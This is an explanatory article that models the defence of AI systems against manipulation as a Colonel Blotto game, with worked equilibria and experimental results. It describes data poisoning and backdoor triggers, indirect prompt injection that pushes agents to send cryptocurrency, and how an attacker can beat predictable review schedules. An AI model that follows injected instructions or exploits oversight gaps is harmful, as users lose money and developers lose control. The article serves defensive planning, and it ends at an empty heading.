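# The Colonel Blotto game and how to divide limited oversight among the ways an AI system can be manipulated

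## How an AI system can be manipulated, and why reviewing it is an allocation problem

The Colonel Blotto game is a mathematical model in which two sides each divide a limited budget among several simultaneous contests. The side that puts more into a contest wins it, and each side tries to maximise the total value of the contests it wins. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces the model to a 1921 paper by the French mathematician Émile Borel and its name to a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force. Researchers have since applied it to elections, advertising and the defence of computer networks.

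Anyone who has to protect an AI system from manipulation faces a similar problem. Most such systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text and then generates its own. Many now work as agents, which search the web, read files and operate other software to carry out tasks for users. An attacker is anyone who tries to make the system act against the wishes of its users or developers. The overseer is the person or organisation that reviews what reaches the system and tries to stop attackers. Outside content reaches the model through several channels, and the overseer cannot check them all thoroughly, so it has to decide how much effort to give each one.

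### The channels

Some manipulation can happen during training, before anyone uses the system. A model first learns from pretraining data, which is text taken largely from the public web. Anthropic points out that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can publish material that may end up in it. Later in training, people compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. Much of this feedback comes from crowdsourcing platforms. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which corrupting 1–5% of the preference data was enough to shift a model's outputs. Planting examples in either kind of data to change how the trained model behaves is called data poisoning.

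The remaining channels carry content to the finished model while it works:

- user messages
- retrieved documents, meaning the web pages, emails and files that the system fetches to answer a request
- tool outputs, meaning whatever other software returns when the agent calls it
- memory, the notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next
- messages from other agents

Outsiders can use even the user's own channel. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes research by the firm Manifold Security on a browser assistant that started certain built-in tasks at a click without checking that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could therefore start those tasks. Separate teams published this attack and three others on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of the others worked through poisoned memory.

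*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples (2025)* describes how models can be manipulated through their training data. The researchers planted documents that taught models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Nearly the same number of documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), although the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the number was 250. The extra clean data therefore did not prevent the attack, and it gave a reviewer more text to search for the same few documents. The leading commercial systems of 2026 are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure to them is an extrapolation. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. The OECD's *AI Data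 Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a covert trade in false data and backdoors, but its machine-written summary gives no figures.

The usual attack through content an agent reads at run time is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in that content and the agent follows them. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency payments. Such attacks are possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and the page's contents as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

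An attack doesn't have to contain an instruction, and it can take very little effort. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked its author first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours. Such a short delay suggests that the chatbots looked the page up rather than trained on it, despite the title of Schneier's post.

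### What review consists of, and why it falls short

An overseer's capacity consists of expert hours, automated checks and test runs. Experts read suspicious material and judge whether it is an attack. Automated checks range from keyword filters to a second language model that looks for passages that seem out of place. They cover far more content than experts do, at a lower cost per item, but make more mistakes. In test runs, which practitioners call red teaming, people or programs attack the system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do.

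Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive of the public web whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. Most of the first matches were harmless, since research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases that attackers use. Google's researchers therefore ran a pattern search over everything, used a language model to classify the matches, and then had people check the results. They judged most of the injections to be pranks or experiments, but the malicious ones rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

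Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, describe the work involved in more detail. They processed 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of one monthly crawl, and collection alone took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers. They rejected machine learning detectors as too resource-intensive at that scale and searched for 3,963 known phrases instead. Together with smaller samples from two other sources, this produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers then sorted the matches, in groups where possible, and confirmed 15,387 as real injections. About half of the matches were therefore harmless, and the filter would have missed attacks in unfamiliar wording.

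This is roughly one confirmed injection per 100,000 addresses in the Common Crawl portion. A person who read one page a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 200 working days, on average, to find one. The other channels are harder to inspect than the public web. Google's scan left out most social media, and no outsider can run a comparable search over private email, tool outputs or agents' memories.

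Test runs also have limits. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, consider a finite list of N possible attacks. They assume that each round of testing finds any given unrepaired attack with probability at least ε, and that every discovery leads to a lasting repair. They prove that ln(N/δ)/ε rounds, rounded up, are enough to find and repair every attack on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million attacks, a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each attack per round and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 18,400 rounds. The result also requires repairs to last, but further training can undo earlier protection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes prompt injection as a problem that a security team cannot solve once and for all.

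Better testing would not settle how to divide the effort, either. The US National Academies pointed out in a discussion of terrorism that red teaming reveals vulnerabilities but does not directly support decisions about how much to invest in one kind of defence at the expense of another.

### Why a ranking of past incidents misleads

Counting past incidents on each channel and giving the most attention to the worst is a sensible way to divide review effort when the incidents are accidents. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares defending sites against chance with defending them against a strategic opponent, in a model where each unit of spending on a site has a constant effect. Against chance, the best policy concentrates resources on the priority sites where they have the greatest impact, while against a strategic opponent it spreads them to reduce the damage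 possible at the most vulnerable site. Neither policy matches the common practice of spending proportionally.

An attacker can respond to the defender's assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. He chooses the middle one, so publishing the ranking makes it wrong.

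Secrecy does not fully remove the difficulty. In a second example from Brown and Cox, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against B, which saves 900,000 lives if B succeeds, or guard lightly against both, which saves 800,000 whichever succeeds. A simple ranking favours guarding against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A when it will not, guarding against B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The difference is modest and depends on what the attacker can learn. If his research is uninformative, guarding against B is the correct choice.

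A two-channel example shows how misleading an incident log can be. Each day an overseer can check either retrieved documents or memory, and an attacker can attack one of them. A check always stops an attack on the channel it covers. The overseer loses 3 from an unchecked attack through documents and 1 from an unchecked attack through memory.

| Overseer's loss | Attack on documents | Attack on memory |
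|---|---|---|
| Check documents | 0 | 1 |
| Check memory | 3 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game, because the attacker gains whatever the overseer loses. An overseer that always checks documents loses 1 a day to attacks on memory, and one that always checks memory loses 3 a day to attacks on documents. The overseer can do better with a mixed strategy, which chooses what to check at random with set probabilities. If it checks documents with probability p and memory the rest of the time, an attack on documents gains 3(1 − p) on average and an attack on memory gains p. The larger of these two gains is smallest when they are equal, at p = 3/4. The expected loss is then 0.75 a day, whichever the attacker targets.

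The same reasoning leads the attacker to target documents a quarter of the time and memory three quarters of the time. Neither side can now gain by changing only its own plan, which makes this pair of plans an equilibrium. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same payoff, so the overseer's expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.75 if it follows its plan.

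After 16 such days, the log shows on average 12 attacks on memory, of which 9 succeeded, and 4 on documents, of which 1 succeeded. Memory looks worse by number of attacks, number of successes and total damage (9 against 3), but documents had a good record because the overseer was checking them. If the overseer responded by moving all its checks to memory, it would leave documents open, and the loss would rise from 0.75 to 3 a day once the attacker noticed.

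### The Colonel Blotto game as a model of oversight

This example is a small Colonel Blotto game in which each side has one indivisible unit of effort and the overseer wins ties. The full game lets both sides split larger budgets over any number of channels. Security researchers have used it before, for example in *Colonel Blotto in the Phishing War* (Chia and Chuang, 2011), but a literature search found no earlier application to the manipulation of AI systems. The mapping below is therefore new and untested in practice. The nearest published proposal, by Kim and colleagues, uses security games, a related model in which a defender commits to random inspections and an attacker picks one target. Majumdar and Chavan also model AI security as an investment game, but their defender divides its money between finding flaws and repairing them, not across channels.

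| Colonel Blotto game | Oversight of an AI system | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Overseer and attacker | One of each |
| Battlefields | Channels | Training data, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory |
| Value of a battlefield | Harm from manipulation through that channel | 1 for each channel |
| Budgets | Total effort available to each side | Overseer 60, attacker 100 |
| Winning rule | More effort wins the channel; the overseer wins ties | 15 units hold against 15 and lose to 16 |
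| Payoff | Overseer: value of the channels it holds; attacker: the rest | The two payoffs add up to 4 |

The model rests on five assumptions, and each is open to doubt. First, losses add up, so holding three channels out of four counts as three quarters of a full success, even if one breach would be enough to empty a user's bank account. Second, both sides move simultaneously, so neither sees the other's allocation before choosing its own. Third, the side that puts more effort into a channel always wins it, whether by one unit or fifty. Fourth, what happens on one channel has no effect on another, although an agent may well save the text of a malicious document to its memory. Fifth, the channels and the ways to attack them are fixed and known to both sides.

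The running example measures an hour of an expert's time, a batch of automated checks and an attacker's afternoon in the same units. This is a simplification, and no one has measured such budgets for either side. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, does give its simulated attackers separate budgets for documents, retrieved comments and tool outputs, but it fixes them so that every defence faces the same attack, not to estimate how much effort real attackers make. The single attacker is also a simplification. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 2,042 hosts, with purposes that ranged from promoting a business to keeping AI systems away from a site's content. Treating them as one attacker with one budget and one plan means preparing for a better-coordinated opponent than has so far been found on the web.

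With 60 units against the attacker's 100, the overseer cannot rely on any fixed division of its effort. If it puts 15 units on each of the four channels and the attacker can predict this, the attacker can take all four by putting 16 on each, using 64 units. Any other fixed split fails in the same way, because the attacker needs only slightly more than 60 units in total to exceed the overseer's allocation on every channel.

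## How the Colonel Blotto game divides a budget

An overseer that cannot win with a fixed split of its effort can still do reasonably well by splitting it at random. In the running example, where the overseer has 60 units and the attacker has 100, the game's solution gives the overseer 30% of the total value on average, whatever the attacker does.

### The formal game

In Paarporn and Marden's notation, the overseer has a budget X and the attacker has a budget Y. There are n channels, and channel c is worth v_c to both sides. The overseer chooses an effort x_c of zero or more for each channel, up to a total of X, and the attacker chooses efforts y_c in the same way, up to a total of Y. The overseer holds a channel if x_c is at least as large as y_c, and its score is the total value of the channels it holds. Unused effort is worth nothing to either side.

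Like the overseer, the attacker cannot rely on a fixed plan, even though its budget is larger. No matter how it divides its 100 units among four channels, the two that receive the least get at most 50 units combined. An overseer that predicts the plan can match the attacker on both and hold at least half of the total value. Both sides therefore need a mixed strategy, and solving the game means finding the right probabilities.

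### From Borel to the General Lotto game

This took most of a century. Borel's 1921 paper presented the game only as an example of mixed strategies and did not solve it, according to Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*. Borel and Jean Ville published solutions in 1938 for three battlefields and equal budgets. (Paarporn and Marden date the solution to 1921.)

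These solutions use the fact that in a triangle with three equal sides, the distances from any inner point to the sides add up to the same total. If the triangle is sized so that this total equals the budget, a player can pick a random point inside it, use the three distances as its efforts on the three battlefields, and always spend exactly its budget. Borel and Ville found ways of picking the point so that the effort on each battlefield was equally likely to be anywhere between zero and two thirds of the budget.

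In 1950 Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner extended the solution to any number of battlefields when budgets are equal, but for unequal budgets they solved only the two-battlefield case. With two battlefields, whatever a player doesn't put on one goes to the other, so a single number describes the plan. With three or more, a player has to control how much each battlefield receives and also make the amounts add up to the budget. In 2006 the economist Brian Roberson solved the game with unequal budgets for any number of equally valuable battlefields. *The Colonel Blotto game* handles the two requirements separately. It first finds how effort on each battlefield must vary, then joins these distributions into complete allocations.

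The General Lotto game removes the second requirement. Each side has to meet its budget only on average, so an overseer with 60 hours a week could spend 90 hours in one week and 30 in another. The economist Roger Myerson used this simplification in 1993 to study elections, and expected it to make more complicated contests solvable. Sergiu Hart named the game in 2008 and used it as a step towards solving Colonel Blotto with whole-number allocations. Kovenock and Roberson solved it for battlefields of different values in a working paper that a journal published in 2021.

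### Solving the running example

In the General Lotto game the solution for four equal channels is short enough to check by hand.

The attacker picks its effort on each channel at random from 0 to 50, with every amount equally likely. This averages 25 a channel, or 100 in total. If the overseer puts x units on a channel, up to 50, it holds the channel with probability x/50. Each unit up to 50 therefore adds two percentage points to the chance of holding a channel, whichever channel it goes to, and any units beyond 50 are wasted. The overseer's 60 units can add at most 120 percentage points across the four channels, so no plan can hold more than 1.2 channels on average, or 30%, against this attacker.

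The overseer leaves each channel unreviewed 40% of the time and otherwise draws its effort evenly from 0 to 50 units. This averages 15 units a channel, or 60 in total. An attack with y units always takes an unreviewed channel and takes a reviewed one with probability y/50, so its overall chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × y/50. Attacking all four channels, however lightly, gives the attacker 40 percentage points from each, and each unit of effort adds 1.2 points. With 100 units, the attacker can reach at most 4 × 40 + 100 × 1.2 = 280 points, which is an average of 2.8 channels, or 70% of the four.

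The attacker can limit the overseer to a 30% share, and the overseer can limit the attacker to 70%. These shares add up to 100%, so neither side can do better by changing its plan, and the two plans form an equilibrium.

The calculation also shows why the two plans differ so much. If the attacker gave up two channels and put 50 units on each of the others, it would take exactly two channels, which is worse than 2.8. Even one unit takes a channel that the overseer has left unreviewed, so the stronger side should always attack every channel. The weaker side gains nothing from covering every channel thinly, because an opponent that can predict this can beat it with few units.

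Against the attacker's random plan, the overseer's even split of 15 units per channel would also hold 1.2 channels on average, so the overseer gains nothing by randomising against an attacker who plays the equilibrium. Randomising protects the overseer against an attacker who would predict the even split and win every channel. The random plan holds at least 30% of the channels on average against any attacker with this budget.

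### The general formula

The same argument works for any budgets. If X is smaller than Y, the attacker draws its effort on each of n equal channels evenly from 0 to 2Y/n. The overseer reviews each channel with probability X/Y, and when it does, it draws from the same range. The overseer's share of the total value is

X/(2Y) if X is below Y, and 1 − Y/(2X) otherwise.

In the second case the two sides swap strategies. The overseer always reviews every channel, and the attacker skips each one with probability 1 − Y/X.

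Kovenock and Roberson reach this result by treating each channel as an auction in which both bidders pay their bids whether they win or lose. Because its budget is limited, each side bids as though it were buying effort at a set price, which is the same on every channel. In the running example, an extra unit of effort is worth 0.02 of a channel to the overseer and 0.012 to the attacker.

The table gives the overseer's share against an attacker with 100 units. The last column is for the stricter game, described later, in which neither side can ever exceed its budget.

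| Overseer's budget | Share if budgets hold on average | Share with four equal channels and hard limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0% |
| 60 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 75% | 75% |
| 500 | 90% | 100% |

In the General Lotto game, each extra unit adds half a percentage point to the overseer's share until its budget equals the attacker's. After that, the returns fall. At 200 units, one more adds only an eighth of a point, and an overseer needs five times the attacker's budget to hold 90%. An overseer that is far behind therefore gains more from each new reviewer than one that is already ahead.

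The overseer's plan also depends on its estimate of the attacker's budget. Suppose it plans for 100 units and the attacker has 150. The attacker can put 37.5 on each channel and take each with probability 85%, leaving the overseer 15%, whereas a plan for 150 units would have held 20%. If the attacker has 200 units, it can put 50 on every channel and take them all. The overseer also does worse if it overestimates the budget. Against an attacker with 50 units, the plan for 100 guarantees 45%, while the correct plan would hold 58%. Real budgets are unknown, so the 30% illustrates how the formula works and is not a forecast.

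### When the budget is a hard limit

Many overseers have a hard limit on their capacity each week and cannot carry over what they didn't use. With hard limits and n equal channels, the General Lotto answer still holds as long as the weaker side's budget is between 2/n and 1 times the stronger side's. With four channels, the weaker side needs at least half the stronger side's budget, so the answer holds for the running example, where the ratio is 0.6.

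To meet its limit, the attacker can draw a random number u between 0 and 50 and put u on one channel and 50 − u on another. It then does the same with a new draw for the remaining two. The amount on each channel is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 50, and the total is always 100.

The overseer needs a more elaborate plan, because it must leave each channel unreviewed 40% of the time and still spend exactly 60. The plan below meets both requirements. The overseer picks a row with the stated probability, draws a number r uniformly at random between 0 and 10, and then assigns the row's four efforts to the four channels in random order.

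| Probability | Efforts on the four channels |
|---|---|
| 24% | 10 + r, 50 − r, 0, 0 |
| 36% | 20 + r, 40 − r, 0, 0 |
| 16% | r, 10 + r, 50 − 2r, 0 |
| 8% | r, 20 + r, 40 − 2r, 0 |
| 16% | r, 40 + r, 20 − 2r, 0 |

Each row adds up to 60. Across the rows, the overseer's effort on each channel it reviews is spread evenly from 0 to 50. The overseer reviews two channels 60% of the time, three channels 40% of the time, and never all four. Other plans have the same property, and an overseer could use any of them.

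A much weaker side does worse when its budget is a hard limit than when it only has to hold on average. The General Lotto plan sometimes puts 50 units on a single channel, which an overseer with a fixed 40 units cannot do. In Kovenock and Roberson's account of this problem, the weaker side focuses on fewer channels at a time as its budget shrinks, until it cannot narrow its focus any further. With n channels, the weaker side wins nothing if it has less than 1/n of the stronger side's budget, because the stronger side can put more than the weaker side's entire budget on every channel at once. For example, an overseer with 20 units wins nothing against an attacker with 100, who can put 25 on each of the four channels.

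The two games become more alike as the number of channels grows. Paarporn and Marden consider the General Lotto formula an accurate approximation with about ten or more channels. An overseer could also move closer to the General Lotto game by making its capacity flexible, for example with overtime or on-call reviewers, so that only its average capacity matters.

### Channels of different value

Now suppose that the harm from manipulation differs by channel, with a value of 4 for training data, 3 for retrieved documents, 2 for tool outputs and 1 for memory. In the General Lotto game, both sides scale their efforts to these values. On each channel, the attacker again draws its effort uniformly at random between zero and a maximum, and the overseer again skips the channel 40% of the time.

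| Channel | Value | Range of effort | Attacker's average | Overseer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4 | 0 to 80 | 40 | 24 |
| Retrieved documents | 3 | 0 to 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Tool outputs | 2 | 0 to 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Memory | 1 | 0 to 20 | 10 | 6 |

Each unit of the overseer's effort on training data raises its chance of holding that channel by 1/80, which is worth 4/80, or 0.05. A unit on memory raises the chance by 1/20, which is also worth 0.05. The other two channels give the same figure, so the overseer gains nothing by moving effort from one channel to another. Its 60 units give it 3 out of a total value of 10, which is again 30%. The same calculation works for the attacker.

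The overseer skips training data, the most valuable channel, as often as it skips memory, and it holds each of them 30% of the time. Training data's higher value affects only how much effort the overseer spends when it does review it. If the overseer always reviewed training data, it would have less effort left for the other channels, and an attacker who knew this would target them.

With a hard limit of 60 units, the overseer cannot follow this plan, because it would sometimes have to spend up to 80 on training data alone. Kovenock and Roberson prove that no equilibrium of the strict game has these distributions when a side's budget is smaller than the most it might have to spend on one channel. The attacker can still follow its part of the plan, using an older method that Kovenock and Roberson describe for splitting a fixed budget so that each part varies evenly over its range. This method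 works when no single channel has more than half of the total value. A hard limit can therefore leave the overseer's share at 30% or reduce it, but cannot raise it. The limit hurts the overseer more when the channels' values are very unequal.

The solution also assumes that each channel is worth the same to both sides, but a thief may care most about the channel that leads to payments while the overseer worries most about training data. In one of Kovenock and Roberson's examples, the two sides have equal budgets and place the same value on battlefields that make up a tenth of the total value. The remaining battlefields fall into two halves, and each player values a different half nine times as much as the other player does. This game has five equilibria with different payoffs, and the same player's score ranges from 54% to 93% of everything it values. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium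 the players will reach.

The overseer's guarantee holds despite this problem, because the 30% figure depends on the attacker's budget and the overseer's own values, not on the attacker's motives. An overseer that plans around the harm each channel could do to it will hold at least 30% of that value, on average, against any attacker with 100 units. But it may miss a chance to do better against an attacker whose interests it understands.

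### What the solution predicts

Four predictions follow for an overseer and an attacker who both play well.

- Average effort is proportional to value. A channel that could do four times as much harm gets four times as much review over a long period.
- The allocation in any one period is unpredictable. In the running example a reviewed channel may receive almost nothing or as much as 50 units, and knowing last week's figure should not help anyone guess this week's.
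- The weaker side often abandons channels completely, while the stronger side always puts something on each. How often the weaker side does so depends only on the ratio of the budgets.
- The number of channels does not change the shares. If the overseer split its four channels into eight with the same total value, both sides would halve their efforts on each and the overseer would still hold 30%.

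Under the last prediction, an added channel that brings new harm still increases the overseer's losses, because it raises the total value at stake while the percentage lost stays the same. The prediction depends on losses adding up across channels. If one breach is enough to defeat the overseer, every additional channel makes its position worse.

### How people play

The closest laboratory test of these predictions used almost the same numbers as the running example. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, asked 128 students at Purdue University to divide tokens among eight boxes. One player in each pair had 120 tokens and the other 200. The average per box is then 15 for the weaker player and 25 for the stronger, as on each channel of the running example, and the theory prescribes the same plans. The players were paid for the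 boxes they won over 15 rounds with the usual winning rule. (In another 15 rounds a higher allocation only made winning more likely.)

The weaker players won 29% of the boxes, close to the predicted 30%. The players' pooled allocations also followed the predicted pattern. Weaker players often left boxes empty, stronger players usually put something in each, and only 0.5% of all allocations exceeded 50 tokens. The main departure was that both sides chose very low and fairly high amounts more often than predicted.

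Individual players were much less random than the pooled figures suggest. In half of the sessions, players met a randomly chosen opponent each round. Stronger players in those sessions left a box's allocation unchanged from one round to the next 52% of the time, and they were more likely to repeat an amount that had just won. In the other sessions, each player faced the same opponent throughout, and stronger players left an allocation unchanged about 18% of the time. For weaker players, the rate was 36% with random opponents and 24% with a fixed opponent. People apparently randomised more when an opponent could notice their habits. Less variation was also associated with lower earnings in these rounds.

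The most successful player among those with changing opponents repeated most of his or her allocations without suffering for it, because no opponent could follow the pattern. An overseer that many unconnected people attack once each may similarly be able to follow a routine for a long time, and its record would look good until one attacker studied the routine.

In *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, Arad and Rubinstein tested a much larger group of people, who played only once. The 6,533 participants were students in game theory courses in 25 countries and readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Each divided 120 troops among six battlefields, and this allocation played against every other participant's in the same tournament. A tie counted as a loss for both sides.

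About 11% of participants put 20 troops on each of the six battlefields. When the researchers matched the entries in each group against each other, this even split won an average of 2.33 battles among the students and 2.09 among the newspaper readers. The best allocation in both groups was 2, 31, 31, 31, 23 and 2, which won an average of 3.83 battles among the students and 3.77 among the readers. The newspaper's winner explained that 31 troops would beat the many people who chose 30, and that two would capture battlefields where others had placed one or none.

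This reasoning worked because participants were predictable. More than half of the numbers they chose were multiples of ten, and they put fewer troops on the first and last battlefields than on those in the middle. In equilibrium, every allocation that players use should earn the same average score, so the large gap between the scores of the even split and the winner shows that play was far from equilibrium. Earlier work by Judith Avrahami and Yaakov Kareev, which Arad and Rubinstein summarise, found a similar preference for safe, middling amounts. Their players divided 24 troops among eight battlefields and mostly put between two and four on each, although in theory they should have used anything from zero to six.

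Arad and Rubinstein's experiment is a weaker test of the theory than the Purdue study because the participants had no chance to learn and the rule on ties changes the game. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) points out that the main solutions, including Roberson's and Hart's, assume that the two payoffs still add up to the same total after a tie. But the experiment is good evidence of how people divide a budget on their first attempt. Someone who allocates review effort by intuition is likely to choose round numbers and even splits, and to neglect whatever comes last on the list.

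If real attackers have predictable habits, an overseer that has studied them can also do better than equilibrium play and hold more than 30%. But any plan built to exploit one attacker's habits has weaknesses that another attacker could exploit. For example, the winning allocation of 2, 31, 31, 31, 23 and 2 would lose to anyone who expected it.

### How language models play

An overseer might use a language model to schedule reviews, and an attacker might use one to plan attacks. Several recent studies have tested how language models play Colonel Blotto and similar games.

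Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran three tournaments in which each entry divided 100 campaign visits among nine states. The entry that won more states won the match, so winning five states counted as much as winning all nine. In the largest tournament, 207 allocations from people competed against 207 from 26 language models. People took the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, against 4.37 for the models.

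The models' entries were more uniform than people's. About 85% of the numbers they chose ended in 0, 1 or 2, and many were close to 11, the number each state gets in an even split. The researchers put 27% of the models' allocations in a category meant to capture near-even splits, compared with 7% of people's. A player who expected this could have won by assigning just 12 or 13 visits to most states.

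Scores varied widely among the models. Each entry played 413 matches, and the published scores imply that the average human entry earned about 238 points and the average model entry about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 averaged between 268 and 294, above the human average but well below the winner's 357. Small and older models lowered the model average. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably more capable, so the result is a poor guide to how well the best models would play now.

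A model may also fail to recognise when it should be unpredictable. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested five models on a game based on an old Chinese story about matching horses in a series of races. The best strategy is to choose as randomly as possible, but the rules make this hard to see. The system supplied random choices on request, so the models only had to decide to use them. The weaker models still played deterministically.

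*MINDGAMES* (2026) provides a larger body of evidence from a 2025 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the competition, 944 agents from 76 teams played four games, including 9,319 matches of Colonel Blotto. Opponents met over several rounds, so an agent could look for patterns in the other side's earlier moves. The organisers considered the Blotto rankings relatively reliable because invalid moves distorted them less than in some of the other games. They also found that the most successful systems repeatedly relied on explicit structure added around the language model. For a review schedule, this structure can be simple. A person or a model estimates the channel values and budgets, and a random number generator draws each period's allocation.

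## When a single breach is enough

The overseer's 30% share in the running example is an average over channels, so each channel the overseer holds counts for something even when the others are lost. For some kinds of manipulation, holding only some of the channels is worth nothing. An attacker who gets an agent to reveal the password to a company's systems doesn't need a second success, and the channels the overseer held do not reduce the damage.

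Economists call this a weakest-link problem, after a 1983 metaphor by Jack Hirshleifer. People on a circular island each build a stretch of dike, and the lowest stretch sets everyone's level of protection. *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) quotes the line "We only have to be lucky once" from the IRA's statement after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher.

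### Which harms add up

Losses add up when each successful manipulation does limited damage and leaves the rest of the system as it was. For example, the web page that falsely ranked its author as a champion hot dog eater misled some readers on one subject, and a chatbot that repeated it was no less reliable on other subjects. An overseer that stops half of such pages prevents about half the harm, so the sum-of-channels objective fits.

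A leaked credential and a hidden backdoor both fit the weakest-link objective. Anyone who knows the backdoor's trigger can use it on every copy of the model, no matter how carefully the overseer has checked retrieved documents and memory.

The same attack can fall under either objective, depending on whose losses count. A web page that tricks an agent into sending cryptocurrency can empty a user's wallet in one successful attack. A company that runs agents for a million users loses one wallet at a time, and its losses add up unless the attack reaches a credential that all the agents share.

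Public opinion can also turn a small breach into a total failure. Arce and colleagues cite evidence that a single terrorist attack makes a change in the target government's cabinet more likely, however many earlier plots the government has stopped. An AI developer whose customers would leave after one publicised breach may be in a similar position, although the evidence covers only governments. The evidence also shows that more severe attacks make a cabinet change even more likely, so the loss is not purely all-or-nothing even for governments.

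### The weakest-link theorem

Under the weakest-link objective, the overseer scores 1 if its effort at least matches the attacker's on every channel, and 0 otherwise. The channels have no separate values. Paarporn and Marden give the solution for budgets that have to hold only on average. With n channels, the overseer's chance of holding everything is

X/(2nY) if X is below nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise.

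This is the General Lotto formula with nY in place of Y, so the overseer does exactly as well as it would in that game against an attacker with n times the budget.

In the running example, the attacker's 100 units count as 400, and the overseer's 60 units give it a 7.5% chance of holding all four channels. Splitting the four channels into eight lowers that chance to 3.75%, whereas splitting made no difference under the sum-of-channels objective. With four channels, the overseer would need 400 units for an even chance and 2,000 units, twenty times the attacker's budget, for a 90% chance. When losses add up, 500 units are enough to hold 90% of the value.

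Closing channels helps as much as adding reviewers. If an overseer could do without agent memory and tool outputs, it would have two channels left and a 15% chance, the same as if it kept all four and doubled its budget. The calculation takes the number of channels as given, although analysts may count them differently.

These chances are for one period, and some breaches are permanent. If the attacker returns every period with a new budget, an overseer with 400 units has an even chance of surviving the first period but about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten.

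### How the two sides play

Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, give strategies for both sides that fit the running example. The overseer reviews nothing on 85% of days. On the other 15%, it draws one number at random between 0 and 200 and puts that amount of review on every channel. Those days take 400 units on average, so the average over all days is 60. The attacker picks one of the four channels at random and puts all its effort there. It draws the amount evenly between 0 and 200, so its effort averages 100.

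Against this overseer, an attack of y units on one channel succeeds with probability 0.85 + 0.15 × y/200, for y up to 200. An attacker that averages 100 units therefore succeeds at most 92.5% of the time. Attacking a second channel does not help, because all channels have the same protection on a given day and the larger attack succeeds whenever the smaller one would.

Against this attacker, a unit of the overseer's effort matters only if the attacker picks the channel it is assigned to. Each unit adds 1/4 × 1/200, or an eighth of a percentage point, to the chance of holding everything. Sixty units add 7.5 points, wherever the overseer puts them. The two plans therefore form an equilibrium.

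The overseer has to use the same amount on every channel. If it drew a separate amount for each channel, with the same probabilities, an attacker that put 25 units on each of the four would fail only about three times in 10,000, because all four defences would have to be strong on the same day.

A fixed split that checks everything lightly every day is as easy to beat as before, and the attacker now has to beat it on only one channel. Many overseers would still prefer it, because leaving a system unreviewed on 85% of days looks irresponsible. Making the daily amount random does not make light review safe, because an attacker that concentrates 100 units on one channel beats any review below that level. Review protects the system only on days when it exceeds 100 units on each channel. The plans in the table all average 60 units a day and put the same random amount on every channel, and the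 table shows how each performs against the attacker's best response.

| Days with any review | Effort on each channel on those days | Chance of holding all four channels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 to 30 | 0% |
| 30% | 0 to 100 | 0% |
| 20% | 0 to 150 | 6.7% |
| 15% | 0 to 200 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 0 to 300 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 0 to 600 | 4.2% |

In practice, the best plan would look like thorough audits of every channel on dates the attacker cannot predict, with little oversight between them.

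This plan depends on saving up effort, since an audit day can take as many as 800 units. An overseer that can never spend more than 60 units in a day always loses to an attacker that puts 100 on one channel. The same hard limit did not hurt the overseer in the sum-of-channels game with four equal channels. But hard limits on both sides would help a much stronger overseer. With 400 units, it could put 100 on every channel each day, which the attacker could never exceed.

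An overseer does worse with a plan designed for the wrong objective. The hard-limit plan that holds 30% of the channels on average never reviews all four at once, so an attacker that puts a little effort into each always breaches at least one. If an overseer whose losses add up used the weakest-link plan, it could count on holding only 13% of the channels instead of 30%.

### Reviewers who can cover more than one channel

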